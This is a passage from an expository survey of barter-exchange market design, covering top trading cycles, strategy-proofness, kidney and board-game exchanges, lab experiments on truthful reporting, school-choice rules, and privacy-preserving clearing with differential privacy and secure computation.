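| The longest chain | Stays available | Yes | No |
| The chain that starts with the highest-priority patient | Goes to the waiting list | No | Yes |
| The chain that starts with the highest-priority patient | Stays available | Yes | Yes |

Choosing the longest chain gives patients a reason to lie, even though it helps the most people at once. Suppose Dora points at the waiting list, Anna and Beth both want Dora's donor, and Carol wants Beth's donor. Anna's second choice is Carol's donor. The longest chain runs from Carol through Beth to Dora. If the operator then gives the kidney of Carol's donor to the waiting list, Anna gets neither of her choices. If she ranks Carol's donor first, the longest chain starts with her, and she gets her second choice.

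The last version in the table is the only one with both guarantees. Krishna and Wang showed in 2007 that it is equivalent to the 1999 housing rule if the waiting list is treated as a vacant room that any number of people can take.

List exchanges have an ethical problem that no choice of chain solves. A patient who can't use her own donor's kidney is most likely to have blood type O and a donor of another type. The exchange therefore tends to move a type O patient to the top of the waiting list, ahead of those already waiting, and to give the list a kidney that type O patients can't use. According to Sönmez and Ünver, only the New England region of the United States adopted list exchanges. Chains that start with an altruistic donor don't put anyone ahead of the patients on the list.

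### Why a second item causes trouble

The guarantees mostly hold when some participants bring no items, but it can be impossible to satisfy them all when some bring several. Suppose Anna brings o1 and o2, Beth brings o3, and each must leave with as many items as she brought.

| Participant | Brings | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | o1, o2 | o3, o2, o1 |
| Beth | o3 | o2, o1, o3 |

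Both want Anna to get o3, but Anna would rather give up o1 and Beth would rather receive o2. Either swap is individually rational and Pareto efficient, so a rule with those two properties has to choose one of them:

- **The rule gives Beth o2.** Anna can claim to like o2 better than o3. Giving up o2 for o3 would then seem to make her worse off, so the rule has to give Beth o1 instead. Anna ends up with o2 and o3, her two favourites.
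- **The rule gives Beth o1.** Beth can claim to like o1 less than her own item. The only remaining trade gives her o2, her first choice.

Whichever swap the rule chooses, one participant gains by lying. So no individually rational and Pareto-efficient rule is strategy-proof in this market, which has only two participants and three items.

Sönmez (1999), in *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, proved a theorem that explains this conflict. It covers many kinds of exchange in which the core is never empty and nobody is indifferent between what she brought and something else. If a rule for such an exchange has all three properties, it always picks a core assignment, and everyone is indifferent between any two core assignments. When each participant brings one item and ranks the items strictly, there is only one core assignment, so this indifference condition holds. In Anna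 and Beth's market, the condition fails because both swaps are in the core and neither woman is indifferent between them.

In larger markets the core may also be empty, as Konishi, Quint and Wako showed in 2001 for exchanges in which everyone brings one item of each type, such as a house and a car. Feng (2023) reports in *Endowments-swapping-proofness and Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets* that they also proved that no rule for these exchanges has all three properties. Both results hold even if participants value a house and a car together at the sum of their separate values.

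### Trading by type or all at once

If everyone has one item of each type, the operator can run a separate TTC exchange for each type. Feng (2025), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, gives the example of ten students who each have a paper to present and a presentation date. They could trade papers in one exchange and dates in another.

Separate exchanges for papers and dates work if a student's ranking of the papers doesn't depend on her date, and her ranking of the dates doesn't depend on her paper. She can then be honest in both, because neither exchange affects the other and she gets the best item within her reach in each. The outcome may not be Pareto efficient, but nobody can improve it by reallocating only papers or only dates. Feng proves that no other individually rational and strategy-proof rule guarantees this much. Klaus showed in 2008 that no strategy-proof rule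 can make some participants better off than they are under the separate exchanges without ever making anyone worse off.

The separate exchanges can miss trades that combine a gain with a loss. Suppose two families each own a house and a car. The first wants the other's house but prefers its own car, while the second wants the other's car but prefers its own house. Separate exchanges leave them with what they have. If each cares more about the item it would gain, both would be better off swapping everything. They can bring this about by each falsely claiming to want both of the other's items, so separate exchanges are not group strategy-proof.

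Alternatively, the operator can require participants to trade either everything they brought or nothing. Each bundle then counts as one item, so TTC is group strategy-proof again. This also works when the items complement each other, for example when a family needs a large car only if it lives in the countryside. The two families above would swap everything. But if both wanted to swap cars and keep their houses, they couldn't trade at all. Feng proves that this is the only individually rational and group strategy-proof rule that never leaves two participants wanting to swap the whole bundles they received.

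An operator should choose separate exchanges if most people want to change one thing, and whole bundles if the items are useful mainly in combination. No solution can do much better when items are complementary. Feng cites a theorem from his work with Klaus and Klijn: if participants may rank bundles in any order, no individually rational and strategy-proof rule can guarantee even that everyone gets her favourite bundle whenever this is possible for all of them at once.

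### Counting wished items

Yes/no lists avoid the conflict if participants care only about how many items they get from their lists. Abbassi, Haghpanah and Mirrokni studied such exchanges in 2015. Each participant has one wish list and would trade any item she brought for any item on it.

Suppose rings can be any length, and the operator maximises the number of trades and breaks ties by a fixed priority order of the participants. Anna then can't gain by shortening her list. If she deletes an item she would have received, the operator has to repair the outcome with a round of changes that starts by taking this item from her. Anna then either gets another item from her list in its place or keeps one more of her own. Any further changes worth making now would also have been worth making before the deletion. Anna therefore never receives more wished items than before, however many she deletes.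 By a similar argument, adding unwanted items doesn't help her either.

In *Strategy-proof exchange under trichotomous preferences*, Manjunath and Westkamp (2021) sort items into three tiers for each participant, with the items she wants at the top, any other items she owns in the middle, and everything else at the bottom. They proved that a priority rule has all three main properties. Under this rule, the first participant gets as many wanted items as any individually rational assignment allows, then the second gets as many as possible without reducing the first participant's number, and so on.

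Most people's preferences are more detailed than this, but the details are hard to collect. If ten people bring three items each, there are 4,060 bundles of three to rank. Manjunath and Westkamp (2025), in *Marginal Mechanisms For Balanced Exchange*, therefore ask how much an operator can do with rankings of single items. Suppose two participants rank four items the same way, and one brought the best and the worst while the other brought the two in the middle. They should swap everything if each prefers the other's pair, but not if each prefers her own. The operator can't tell which is true from rankings of single items.

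The 2025 paper shows that three tiers are about the limit of what a participant can report if the rule is to be individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof. If her middle tier may also contain other people's items, which she regards as no better or worse than her own items there, the operator can still always find an individually rational and efficient outcome. However, no rule that does so is strategy-proof when there are at least four participants and at least one of them has several items. If participants may also put their own items in the bottom tier, the lists no longer contain enough information to guarantee an outcome that is both individually rational and efficient. The proof uses at least three participants with at least four items each.

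Participants have little reason to list other people's items in the middle tier, although letting them do so helps the operator find more trades. In a 2026 revision, Manjunath and Westkamp show that under the priority rule, a participant always does best by reporting her top tier honestly and leaving other people's items out of her middle tier. They suggest asking for the middle tier gradually. In the 2025 version of this method, the operator uses a participant's middle tier only when she can no longer get more items from her top tier, so what she reports about the middle tier can't reduce the number of wanted items she gets.

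### Several games in a math trade

The proof for a single wish list doesn't cover math trades, where each game has its own want list. Suppose Anna offers two games, A and B. Game A could trade in a ring of five with four other people's games, or A and B could both trade in a ring of four with two other people's games. The program can carry out only one ring because both need A, and it chooses the ring of five. If Anna deletes the wish that makes this ring possible, the program chooses the ring of four and she trades both games.

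The moderator also has to choose whether to maximise the number of games traded or the number of people who trade. If she maximises games, a few people with large collections may do most of the trading. *Tropical Vertex-Disjoint Cycles of a Vertex-Colored Digraph* proves that maximising the number of people who trade at least one game is NP-hard, even if nobody brings more than two. Maximising games still guarantees that at least half the maximum possible number of people trade if each brings at most two games, or at least a fifth if the limit is five.

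### Hiding items

A participant with several items can also leave some of them out of the exchange. In the market with Beth, Anna could hide o2. Beth would then accept o1 for o3, and Anna would have both of her favourites without lying about her preferences. *Some characterizations of TTC in multiple-object reallocation problems* (Coreno and Feng, 2024) proves that when participants may bring several items, under every rule that always chooses a core assignment, a participant can sometimes gain by hiding items.

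In kidney exchange, a hospital that has several patients with donors can arrange the easy swaps among its own patients and send only the difficult cases to the exchange. This is a serious problem, and Ashlagi and Roth reported in 2014 that American hospitals were already doing it.

An example shows why it is hard to prevent. Imagine seven patients in a line, each of whom can swap donors only with the patients next to her:

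| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | B | A | A | A | B | B | A |

At most six of the seven patients can get a transplant, and when six do, the one left out is patient 1, 3, 5 or 7. If the exchange leaves out 3 or 7, hospital A could have got kidneys for all four of its patients by swapping 2 with 3 internally and reporting only 4 and 7. The exchange would then have swapped 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. If the exchange leaves out 1 or 5, hospital B could have got kidneys for all three of its patients by swapping 5 with 6 internally. The exchange would then have swapped 1 with 2 and 3 with 4.

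Any rule that maximises the number of transplants among the reported patients therefore gives one of the hospitals a reason to hide some of its patients. If both hospitals hide patients, only patients 1, 4 and 7 remain in the exchange, and none of them can swap. The total falls from six transplants to four.

The operator could promise each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange by itself. This would give hospitals a reason to join, but the incentive to hide patients in the example would remain. Each hospital can arrange only two transplants internally, and every way of making six transplants already gives hospital A at least three and hospital B at least two. To remove the incentive, the operator would have to accept fewer transplants than the maximum in some cases.

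## Whether participants see that honesty pays

People may submit false lists even under a strategy-proof rule, where honesty never leaves them worse off than lying would. The American programme that matches medical graduates to hospital jobs prominently advises applicants to rank the jobs in their true order, and for practical purposes nobody gains by doing anything else. Yet when Rees-Jones (2018) surveyed graduating students, 17% said they had submitted an untruthful list.

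Such mistakes can also hurt other people. In the six-participant market that we cleared earlier with top trading cycles (TTC), participant 5 lost her trade by listing only o3. Her lie also moved participant 2, who did nothing wrong, from her second choice to her third.

### Why the best list is not obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard. When a participant must choose between an honest answer and a lie, honesty is obviously best if the worst result she could still get by being honest is at least as good as the best she could get by lying. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if the operator can run it so that this is true for every participant at every such choice.

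Picking in a fixed order passes this test if people choose in person. When Anna's turn comes, she sees what is left and can do no better than take her favourite. The same rule fails if the operator collects ranked lists beforehand. Suppose two people pick before Anna, who ranks the items o1, o2, o3. Her honest list gets her o3 if they take o1 and o2, while a list with o2 first gets her o2 if they leave it. She can still never gain by lying, but to see this she has to compare the two lists for each pair of items the others might take.

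TTC fails however the operator runs it, as long as there are at least three participants. Li's proof uses a market of three in which everyone prefers both of the other items to her own. Participant 1's true ranking is o2, o3, o1. This table shows what she receives in each possible case:

| First choices of the others | 1 puts o2 first (honest) | 1 puts o3 first (lie) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 wants o3, 3 wants o2 | o1 | o1 |
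| 2 wants o1, 3 wants o1 | o2 | o3 |
| 2 wants o1, 3 wants o2 | o2 | o3 |
| 2 wants o3, 3 wants o1 | o2 | o3 |

In every row, honesty does at least as well as the lie. But she prefers the best result in the lying column, o3, to the worst result in the honest column, o1, so someone who compares the columns without matching up the rows may think the lie is safer.

The operator can't avoid this by asking for the lists piece by piece. Each participant in this market has only two possible rankings, so any useful question amounts to asking her which one is hers. Whoever gets the first such question must answer before the others have revealed anything, and since the market is symmetric, the same table applies to her. The problem remains in a larger market, because three of the participants could still have these rankings.

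Li shows that a strategy is obviously best exactly when someone who can't reason about hypothetical cases can recognise it as best. Such a person knows which results each answer might lead to, but can't work out, for example, that "if this lie would get me o2, the truth would get me o2 as well".

His second theorem assumes that the operator deals with each participant privately, and that a participant can hold her only to promises that the participant could catch her breaking. The rules she can carry out under these conditions are exactly the obviously strategy-proof ones. TTC is not among them, because a participant who gets her own item back cannot tell from her own dealings with the operator whether nobody suitable wanted it or the operator favoured a friend.

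Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, extended obvious strategy-proofness to groups of participants and found that exactly the same rules satisfy both standards.

### When TTC can pass

Troyan (2019), in *Obviously Strategy‐Proof Implementation of Top Trading Cycles*, looked for exceptions in a wider setting, where each item has its own priority order of people and belongs to whoever ranks first among those still in the market. He proved that TTC can be obviously strategy-proof if there are no three people and three items where each person ranks ahead of the other two for a different item. He noted that priority orders are unlikely to meet this condition in most applications.

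Troyan also claimed the converse, that TTC is obviously strategy-proof only if his condition holds. *Obviously Strategy-proof Implementation of Assignment Rules* (Mandal and Roy, 2020) gives a counterexample with four people and four items. Three of the people violate his condition, but they never own the three items at the same time. The correct condition is that at every stage, at most two people own all the remaining items. This still excludes an ordinary exchange with three or more participants, because each of them owns the item she brought.

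Mandal and Roy suggest how an operator could explain the rule when the condition does hold:

1. She calls in the current owners, of whom there are at most two, and shows each of them what she owns.
2. Each owner can take one of her own items and leave, or wait for something better. If she waits, she can still take any of these items later.
3. If both wait, each takes her favourite from the other's items.

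If an owner's favourite item is one of her own, she can take it at once. If not, she loses nothing by waiting, so neither owner has to think about what the other might do.

TTC can also pass if some rankings are impossible. *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles* (Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura, 2026) cites a result by Tamura for single-dipped rankings, such as those of houses along a road where everyone's favourite is one of the two end houses. The operator can ask an end owner whether she prefers her own house or the one at the other end. If she prefers her own, she keeps it and leaves. If she prefers the other, the operator asks its owner the same question. They swap if the second owner also prefers the other house. Otherwise the second owner leaves with her own house, and the operator asks the first owner, who still has hers, about the new end of the road. The first owner therefore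 never loses anything by saying that she wants the other house.

### Lies that are obviously worth telling

We can also ask for less than strategy-proofness and rule out only obvious lies. In *Obvious manipulations*, Troyan and Morrill (2020) call a profitable lie obvious if its best possible result is better than the best from honesty, or its worst possible result is better than the worst from honesty. These are exactly the lies that someone who can't reason about hypothetical cases would recognise as profitable.

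The Boston mechanism for school places allows such lies. It fills as many places as possible with first choices before it considers second choices. Suppose Anna has the highest priority at her second-choice school. Lying by ranking that school first improves her worst possible result, because she is certain to get in. If she is honest, her first choice may reject her, and her second choice may be full by then.

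For barter exchanges, this weaker standard turns out to rule out almost nothing. Demoor, Jané-Ballarín and colleagues (2026), in *Non-obvious Manipulability with Groups in Shapley–Scarf Housing Markets*, prove that every individually rational and Pareto-efficient rule meets it:

- **The worst result.** Everyone else might want to keep her own item. Anna then keeps hers whatever she submits, so no lie can guarantee her anything better. Honesty never gives her anything worse, because the rule is individually rational.
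- **The best result.** The owner of Anna's favourite item might want only Anna's item, while everyone else wants to keep her own. An efficient rule then has to let the two swap, so Anna can already get her favourite by being honest.

Doi and colleagues prove that pair efficiency is enough, and that the result also holds for some restricted sets of rankings, including single-peaked ones.

An operator who picks the individually rational and efficient assignment with the most trades can therefore say that her rule has no obvious lies. But in the earlier market of three, participant 1 can still get her first choice instead of her second by deleting an item from her list. The weaker standard only means that she needs to know something about the other lists to see that this lie would help her.

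People often know something about each other's lists, so Doi and colleagues extend the standard to groups that lie together. They compare the best and worst results a group could get by lying with those it could get by being honest, counting a result as better if some member gains and none loses. TTC is the only individually rational and pair-efficient rule under which no group has an obviously profitable lie.

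The proof is short if we assume Pareto efficiency. Suppose a rule sometimes chooses an assignment outside the core. Then some group could have traded its own items so that one member gained and none lost. If each member lists only the item she would get in that trade, followed by her own, an efficient and individually rational rule has to carry out the trade whatever outsiders submit. So the group can guarantee itself this result by lying, while honesty sometimes gives it a worse one. With strict rankings, only TTC always chooses the core assignment, so only TTC can avoid this problem. It does avoid it, because it is group strategy-proof.

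In the market of three, participants 1 and 2 are such a group. They like each other's items best, so they can guarantee their swap by each listing only the other's item. Two friends in a board-game exchange could easily think of this.

Demoor and colleagues consider a different kind of group, whose members know each other's lists but lie individually. This describes a hospital or a country that is deciding whether to join a larger kidney exchange. They propose running TTC within each group first, and then running it again for everyone with the items people now hold. In their example, participants 1 and 2 belong to one group and participant 3 to another:

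| Participant | Wish list, best first | Ordinary TTC | Groups first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | o3, o2, o1 | o1 | o3 |
| 2 | o3, o1, o2 | o3 | o1 |
| 3 | o2, o1, o3 | o2 | o2 |

Participants 1 and 2 first swap with each other, and participant 1 then trades o2 to participant 3 for o3. Nobody ends up worse off than if her group had stayed away. Under ordinary TTC, by contrast, participant 1 would have done better trading only within her group.

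The new rule isn't strategy-proof. If participant 2 pretends to prefer her own item to o1, she avoids the first swap and then gets o3 from participant 3. But she knows only participant 1's list. If participant 3 didn't want o2, lying would leave participant 2 with o2 instead of o1, which she prefers. The lie improves neither her best nor her worst result, so it isn't an obvious manipulation. Experiments are needed to find out whether real participants would resist the temptation to lie.

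### What people do in the laboratory

Li tested the difference between submitting a list and picking in turn. Subjects in groups of four had to divide four money prizes, whose values they could all see. In one version they submitted ranked lists, and a computer gave each person in priority order the highest prize on her list that was still available. In the other version each person saw the remaining prizes when her turn came and picked one. The rule is the same in both, so theory predicts the same result. The table shows how often a game ended differently from how it would have if everyone had played the best strategy:

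| Experiment | Subjects | Ranked lists | Picking in turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten rounds, prizes up to $1.25 | 144 | 36% | 7% |
| One round, prizes up to $15 | 404 | 40% | 8% |

In the single-round experiment, a third of the participants who submitted lists ranked the prizes incorrectly, although a correct ranking only required putting sums of money in order. Their mistakes cost them $2.30 on average. The most common mistake was to put the second-best prize first, perhaps because they expected someone else to take the best one.

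Practice helped little, if at all, in the ten-round experiment. The share of list games that went wrong fell from 43% in the first five rounds to 29% in the last five, but this could have been due to chance. Li also found fewer mistakes in ascending auctions than in equivalent sealed-bid auctions, so the effect is not limited to dividing prizes.

These experiments don't test TTC. But TTC is harder to follow than picking in order, so there is little reason to expect participants to make fewer mistakes in their lists under it. Participants weren't told that honesty was the best strategy, so the results also don't show how much telling them would have helped.

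In *Improving Efficiency of On-Campus Housing* (2002), Chen and Sönmez tested the 1999 housing rule, a form of TTC, in an experiment with 12 houses and 12 participants, nine of them tenants and three newcomers. The rule did better than the usual lottery, which some tenants avoid for fear of getting a worse house.

In a smaller follow-up, Chen and Sönmez (2004) chose the payoffs so that a tenant who cared only about her average payoff would slightly prefer to enter. The lottery still wasted a significant part of the possible gains.

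However, a rule that protects tenants may not persuade them to join. In a later laboratory test of campus housing, with houses in several tiers, only around 40% of subjects took part, and the rate was low even under a version of TTC that gave them no reason to stay out. Around 90% of those who took part ranked the houses honestly. An operator who looked only at the submitted lists would miss the low participation, which was the larger problem.

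Most other experiments with TTC concern school places. They usually compare it with the Boston mechanism and with deferred acceptance, which is also strategy-proof for students. Under deferred acceptance, students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice.

In the experiment by Chen and Sönmez (2006), 64% of subjects reported honestly under deferred acceptance. Subjects were more honest under both strategy-proof rules than under the Boston mechanism. This evidence later helped persuade Boston's school officials to change their rule.

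*School Choice and Information* (Pais and Pintér, 2006) found that subjects were as honest under TTC as under deferred acceptance. In the published version of that experiment, between 67% and 82% of subjects were honest under deferred acceptance, depending on how much they knew about the others. Honesty was much more common when subjects knew nothing about the others' preferences.

In *School choice under complete information* (Chen, Liang and Sönmez, 2016), subjects were told everything about each other's preferences, and they reported more honestly under TTC than under either of the other rules. So the experiments give conflicting results on whether people understand TTC better or worse than deferred acceptance. In all of them, a sizeable minority misreported even under rules that never reward it.

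Limiting the length of the wish list can add to the problem. In school-choice experiments, more subjects misreported when there was a limit on how many schools they could list, mostly to make room for a safe school. They had a good reason, because the limit removes the guarantee that honesty is best. A participant in a barter exchange can always keep her own item, but with only five places on her list she might still leave out a popular item to make room for one she is more likely to get.

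### School places in New Orleans

New Orleans used TTC to assign school places in 2012 and replaced it with deferred acceptance a year later, partly because TTC was harder to explain.

*Top Trading Cycles in Prioritized Matching* describes how TTC works for schools. In this 2018 account, each student points at her favourite school, each school points at the student with the highest priority there, and students in a ring get the places they point at. In effect, students trade their priorities. In this example each school has one place:

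| Student | Schools, best first | TTC | Deferred acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B, A, C | B | A |
| 2 | A, B, C | C | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A | B |

School A's priority order is 1, 2, 3 and school B's is 3, 1, 2. Under TTC, students 1 and 3 trade priorities and both get their first choice. But school A then admits student 3 even though student 2 wanted the place and has higher priority there. Economists call this justified envy. Deferred acceptance rules it out, but in this market it makes students 1 and 3 worse off without helping student 2.

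A school official who uses deferred acceptance can tell a rejected family that every admitted student had higher priority. Under TTC, she has to explain why student 3 could use student 1's priority, which is much harder to defend if student 1 has it for living next door.

This problem doesn't arise in a barter exchange. If student 1 had owned the place at school A, nobody would think that student 2 had a claim to it. People are used to owners trading with anyone they like, and the operator can also explain the result with prices.

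A family choosing a school and a board-game owner looking for a trade both have to believe that ranking a popular choice first won't hurt their chances of getting their second choice if they miss the first. A family with no guaranteed place may find this harder to accept because it could end up at a school it dislikes, whereas the board-game owner will at worst keep her own game.

The New Orleans case is weak evidence about whether participants in a barter exchange would lie. One district dropped a rule after a single year, which doesn't show how many families misreported under it. The case is better evidence that people who run an assignment system care whether they can explain its results.

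### What to tell participants

An operator should first ask whether she needs lists. If nobody owns the items, as with rooms left by last year's graduates, she can have people pick in turn from what remains. Showing people the available prizes cut the error rate by about four-fifths in Li's experiments, which is strong support for this approach.

TTC needs lists. The operator could put a notice like this on the form:

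> List every item you would rather have than your own, with your favourite first. The other participants' lists determine which items you can get, and you will receive whichever of those you ranked highest. Putting a popular item first does not reduce your chance of getting your second choice. If you can't get anything on your list, you keep your own item.

The notice doesn't mention rings because a participant doesn't need to know how the operator finds a trade, only that her own list can't change which items are available to her. The full procedure and a worked example are on another page.

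The evidence for this wording is indirect. Li's subjects made few mistakes when they could see what was available, but participants learn from the notice only that a set of available items exists. The operator could show one participant this set by collecting everyone else's list first, but can't do so for every participant, because each person's set depends on the other lists. The survey of medical graduates also suggests that even prominent advice won't persuade everybody.

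Some participants will doubt the notice because they have heard such promises before. Li mentions that Google's marketing once appeared to imply that its advertising auction was strategy-proof when it wasn't. After the exchange, an operator can address such doubts by rerunning the clearing without a participant's list and telling her which items she could have received. She can then check that she got the one she ranked highest among them. The check comes too late for her to change her list, and it reveals something about what others wanted, but it may make her more willing to trust the rule next time.

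The operator must not use this notice with a rule that lacks the guarantee, such as one that maximises trades on ranked lists. For yes/no lists under a strategy-proof rule, she can ask participants to list every item they would accept and nothing else, and tell them that a longer honest list never reduces their chance of a trade. In either case, the form should have room for every item a participant wants to list.

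Once the results are final, the operator can ask participants whether their lists matched their real wishes and, if not, why. If several say they left out a popular item because they didn't expect to get it, she knows to rewrite the sentence in the notice that covers this.

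## Keeping wish lists secret

A wish list can be private in two senses. So far, "private" has meant that only the participant knows what she wants, so the operator has to give her a reason to report it honestly. It can also mean that nobody else learns what she wants after she reports it. The 2014 math trade was private only in the first sense, because the moderator later published every want list.

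Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest list gets a participant the best result she can have in this exchange, but someone who sees the list can still use it against her elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Electronic Bartering* (Wüller, 2018) deals with this risk in bargaining. If one trader would give up to eight units of a good and another would accept six, the second will hold out for eight once she learns the first trader's limit. Similarly, a board-game owner whose list shows fifteen acceptable games can expect private offers of the game ranked fifteenth.

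A kidney patient's wish list is medical data. In *SPIKE*, Birka, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) argue that current programmes' data protection procedures are so complicated that they effectively exclude smaller hospitals, which leaves fewer possible matches for everyone.

Participants may also distrust the operator, who could favour a friend or take a bribe. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Approximation of the Kidney Exchange Problem* (Breuer, Meyer and Wetzel, 2023) reports that Germany and Brazil did not allow kidney exchange for fear of manipulation, corruption and coercion. A change to the German law was under review when Meyer and Mühlfeld wrote *Privacy-preserving Kidney Donor Exchange*, which reports on a research project that ran until November 2024.

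### What the results give away

Even if the operator keeps the lists secret, the results reveal part of them. Under an individually rational rule, anyone who trades prefers the item she receives to her own, so readers of a published ring learn this about every member. If the operator also publishes the rounds of top trading cycles (TTC), readers learn that each participant prefers her new item to everything else that left in the same round or later. In the six-participant market, they would learn that o4 is participant 3's first choice, and that participant 1 prefers o2 to o1, o5 and o6.

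A participant who sees only her own result still learns something about the others' wish lists. If Anna and Beth swap, Anna knows that Beth prefers Anna's item to the one Beth brought. If Anna listed Beth's item and both kept what they brought, Anna knows under an efficient rule that Beth did not want Anna's item.

The check suggested in the previous section reveals more, because the operator tells a participant which items she could have received. Participant 5 would learn that she could have had o6, which is possible only if participant 6 preferred another item to her own.

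### Measuring the leak

Differential privacy, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. It applies to rules that involve chance. Let M be the rule, and let x and x′ be any two entries that Anna might submit, each consisting of her item and her list. The others' entries stay fixed. For every set B of possible results, the rule must satisfy

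P(M(x, others) is in B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′, others) is in B) + δ.

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so changing Anna's entry can make a result at most 11% more likely, apart from δ, a tiny allowance for failures such as one in a million. Someone who sees the result can therefore hardly tell which entry Anna submitted.

If the result includes what Anna receives, this condition rules out almost all trade. Suppose x′ is a list on which she refuses everything. An individually rational rule then gives her someone else's item with probability zero. By the formula, her chance of trading under any other list is at most e^ε · 0 + δ = δ.

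Joint differential privacy applies the condition only to what the other participants receive, not to Anna's own result, so it protects her even if they all compare their results. In *Private Pareto Optimal Exchange*, Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2014) cite a result by Hsu and co-authors that a market with buyers and sellers can come close to the best outcome while protecting the buyers in this way, and prove that a barter exchange cannot.

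### Why others notice a refusal

The proof uses a market with two types of item. Suppose 100 people own an A and 100 own a B. Everyone else wants the other type, but nobody knows whether Anna, who owns an A, is willing to trade.

If the other 199 compare their results, they can work out by counting whether Anna traded. The owners of B received exactly as many As as the other owners of A received Bs if she kept her item, and one more if she traded.

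If Anna refuses to trade, an individually rational rule leaves her with her A, so the two numbers differ with probability zero. Joint differential privacy then allows them to differ with probability at most δ when she is willing to trade, so she almost never trades even then. The same argument applies to each of the other 199, so almost nobody trades in a market where all 200 could have got what they wanted.

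Buyers in an ordinary market don't cause this problem. They bring no items, so a buyer who refuses takes nothing away from the others.

The theorem that Kannan and colleagues state is weaker than this argument. They call an assignment α-approximately Pareto efficient if nobody can improve the results of more than a fraction α of the participants without making someone worse off. If an individually rational rule satisfies joint differential privacy and achieves this with probability at least 1 − β, they show that

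α ≥ 1 − (e^ε + δ) / ((1 − β)(e^ε + 1)).

When ε is 0.1 and δ and β are both zero, α is at least 0.475. In both versions, the loss does not shrink as the exchange grows.

### Hiding one wish among many

Kannan and colleagues therefore relax the condition again. Marginal differential privacy applies the formula separately to what each of the other participants receives, so it protects Anna from any participant who doesn't compare results with anyone else.

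This helps only if the items come in many copies. If every item is unique, Beth can receive Anna's item only if Anna is willing to give it up, so Beth's chance of getting it is again at most δ. But if hundreds of people own the same type of item, Beth learns little about any particular owner from receiving one.

Their rule is a version of TTC in which the arrows connect types instead of people:

1. For each pair of types, the operator counts the owners of the first who want the second most. She adds random noise to each count and subtracts a safety margin, so that the noisy count is almost certainly below the true one.
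2. She looks for a ring of types in which every noisy count is at least one. The smallest count in the ring determines how many people trade along each arrow.
3. She picks those people at random from everyone who wants that trade, and repeats the search.
4. When no ring is left, she removes a type with few remaining owners, who keep their items. People who wanted that type point at their next choice, and she starts again with fresh noise.

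If the noise makes a count too high, the operator cancels all trades and participants keep their own items, so the rule is always individually rational.

Suppose 1,000 owners of A want a B, 1,000 owners of B want an A, and the operator lets 950 on each side trade. Beth, who owns an A, has a 95.0% chance of trading. If another owner of A refused to trade, Beth's chance would be 950 in 999, or 95.1%. She can therefore learn almost nothing about that person from her own result.

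The drawback is that 50 willing people on each side miss out. With n participants and k types, the proportion who could still gain without hurting anyone is at most about k^4.5/(εn), ignoring constants and logarithms. When ε is 1 and there are four types, this bound falls to 10% at about 5,000 participants. With ten types, reaching 10% takes more than 300,000. A more careful analysis might lower these numbers, but Kannan and colleagues prove that the loss must grow at least in proportion to k.

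The protection also has gaps. Participants who compare their results may still work out what Anna wanted by counting, and the operator sees every list. The definition covers only the type of item each person receives, so if Beth posts her item directly to Anna, Beth will learn from the address that Anna wanted it.

The noise can also give people a reason to lie. Suppose only five owners of A want a B most, and hundreds want a C most. The safety margin reduces the count for the group of five to zero, so no ring includes them. If the operator removes type A next, the five keep their own items, although they would probably have got a C by listing it first. Kannan and colleagues leave open whether a rule can offer this kind of privacy and also be strategy-proof.

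An operator with some spare items, such as kidneys from altruistic donors, can achieve joint differential privacy after all. Others can no longer tell by counting whether Anna gave up her item, because a spare might have taken its place. The number of spares needed grows roughly with k√n, so an exchange four times as large needs about twice as many if k stays the same.

### Clearing the exchange without showing anyone the lists

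Secure multi-party computation is useful when participants don't trust the operator. Several computers work out the result together, but none of them has access to the data. *A Privacy-Preserving Protocol for the Kidney Exchange Problem* (2020) was the first to apply it to kidney exchange.

One way to do this is to split each secret into random parts. Suppose a hospital wants to submit a 1, meaning yes. It can send 58 to one server, 21 to a second and 22 to a third. These add up to 101, which is 1 if we keep only the last two digits. Each number looks random on its own. The servers can add two secrets by adding their own parts, and they can multiply two secrets by exchanging messages that reveal nothing about either one. They can build any clearing rule from these two operations, but the rule runs much more slowly than usual.

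The 2023 protocol by Breuer and colleagues has four phases:

1. **Construction.** Hospitals send the servers split medical data. The servers work out which donors suit which patients, without seeing the answers, and shuffle the patient-donor pairs.
2. **Evaluation.** They give a score to every conceivable group of two or three pairs, which is zero if the group cannot trade. They have to include impossible groups because skipping one would reveal that it is impossible. With 200 pairs, there are about 1.3 million groups.
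3. **Approximation.** They choose the group with the highest score, set the score of every overlapping group to zero, and repeat. The number of repetitions depends only on the number of pairs, so the running time doesn't show how many trades they found.
4. **Resolution.** They undo the shuffle and send each hospital the parts of its own result, which only the hospital puts together.

Each hospital learns who will give to its patients and who will receive from its donors, and whatever it can deduce from that. Some other protocols reveal slightly more. For example, the one by Birka and colleagues also reveals how many possible rings there are.

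Breuer and colleagues measured these running times with three servers and a 20-millisecond network delay, assuming that at most one server is corrupt:

| Patient-donor pairs | Swaps only, server may cheat | Rings of up to three, server only spies | Rings of up to three, server may cheat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13 seconds | 12 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 40 | 1 minute | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
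| 100 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 200 | 12 minutes | 23 minutes | 3.9 hours |

Four hours is fast enough for a programme that looks for matches once a day. Methods that find the largest possible number of transplants are much slower. The 2020 protocol took more than 13 hours for nine pairs. The protocol in *Privacy-Preserving Maximum Matching on General Graphs* (2022), which allows only swaps, took more than five days for 65 pairs.

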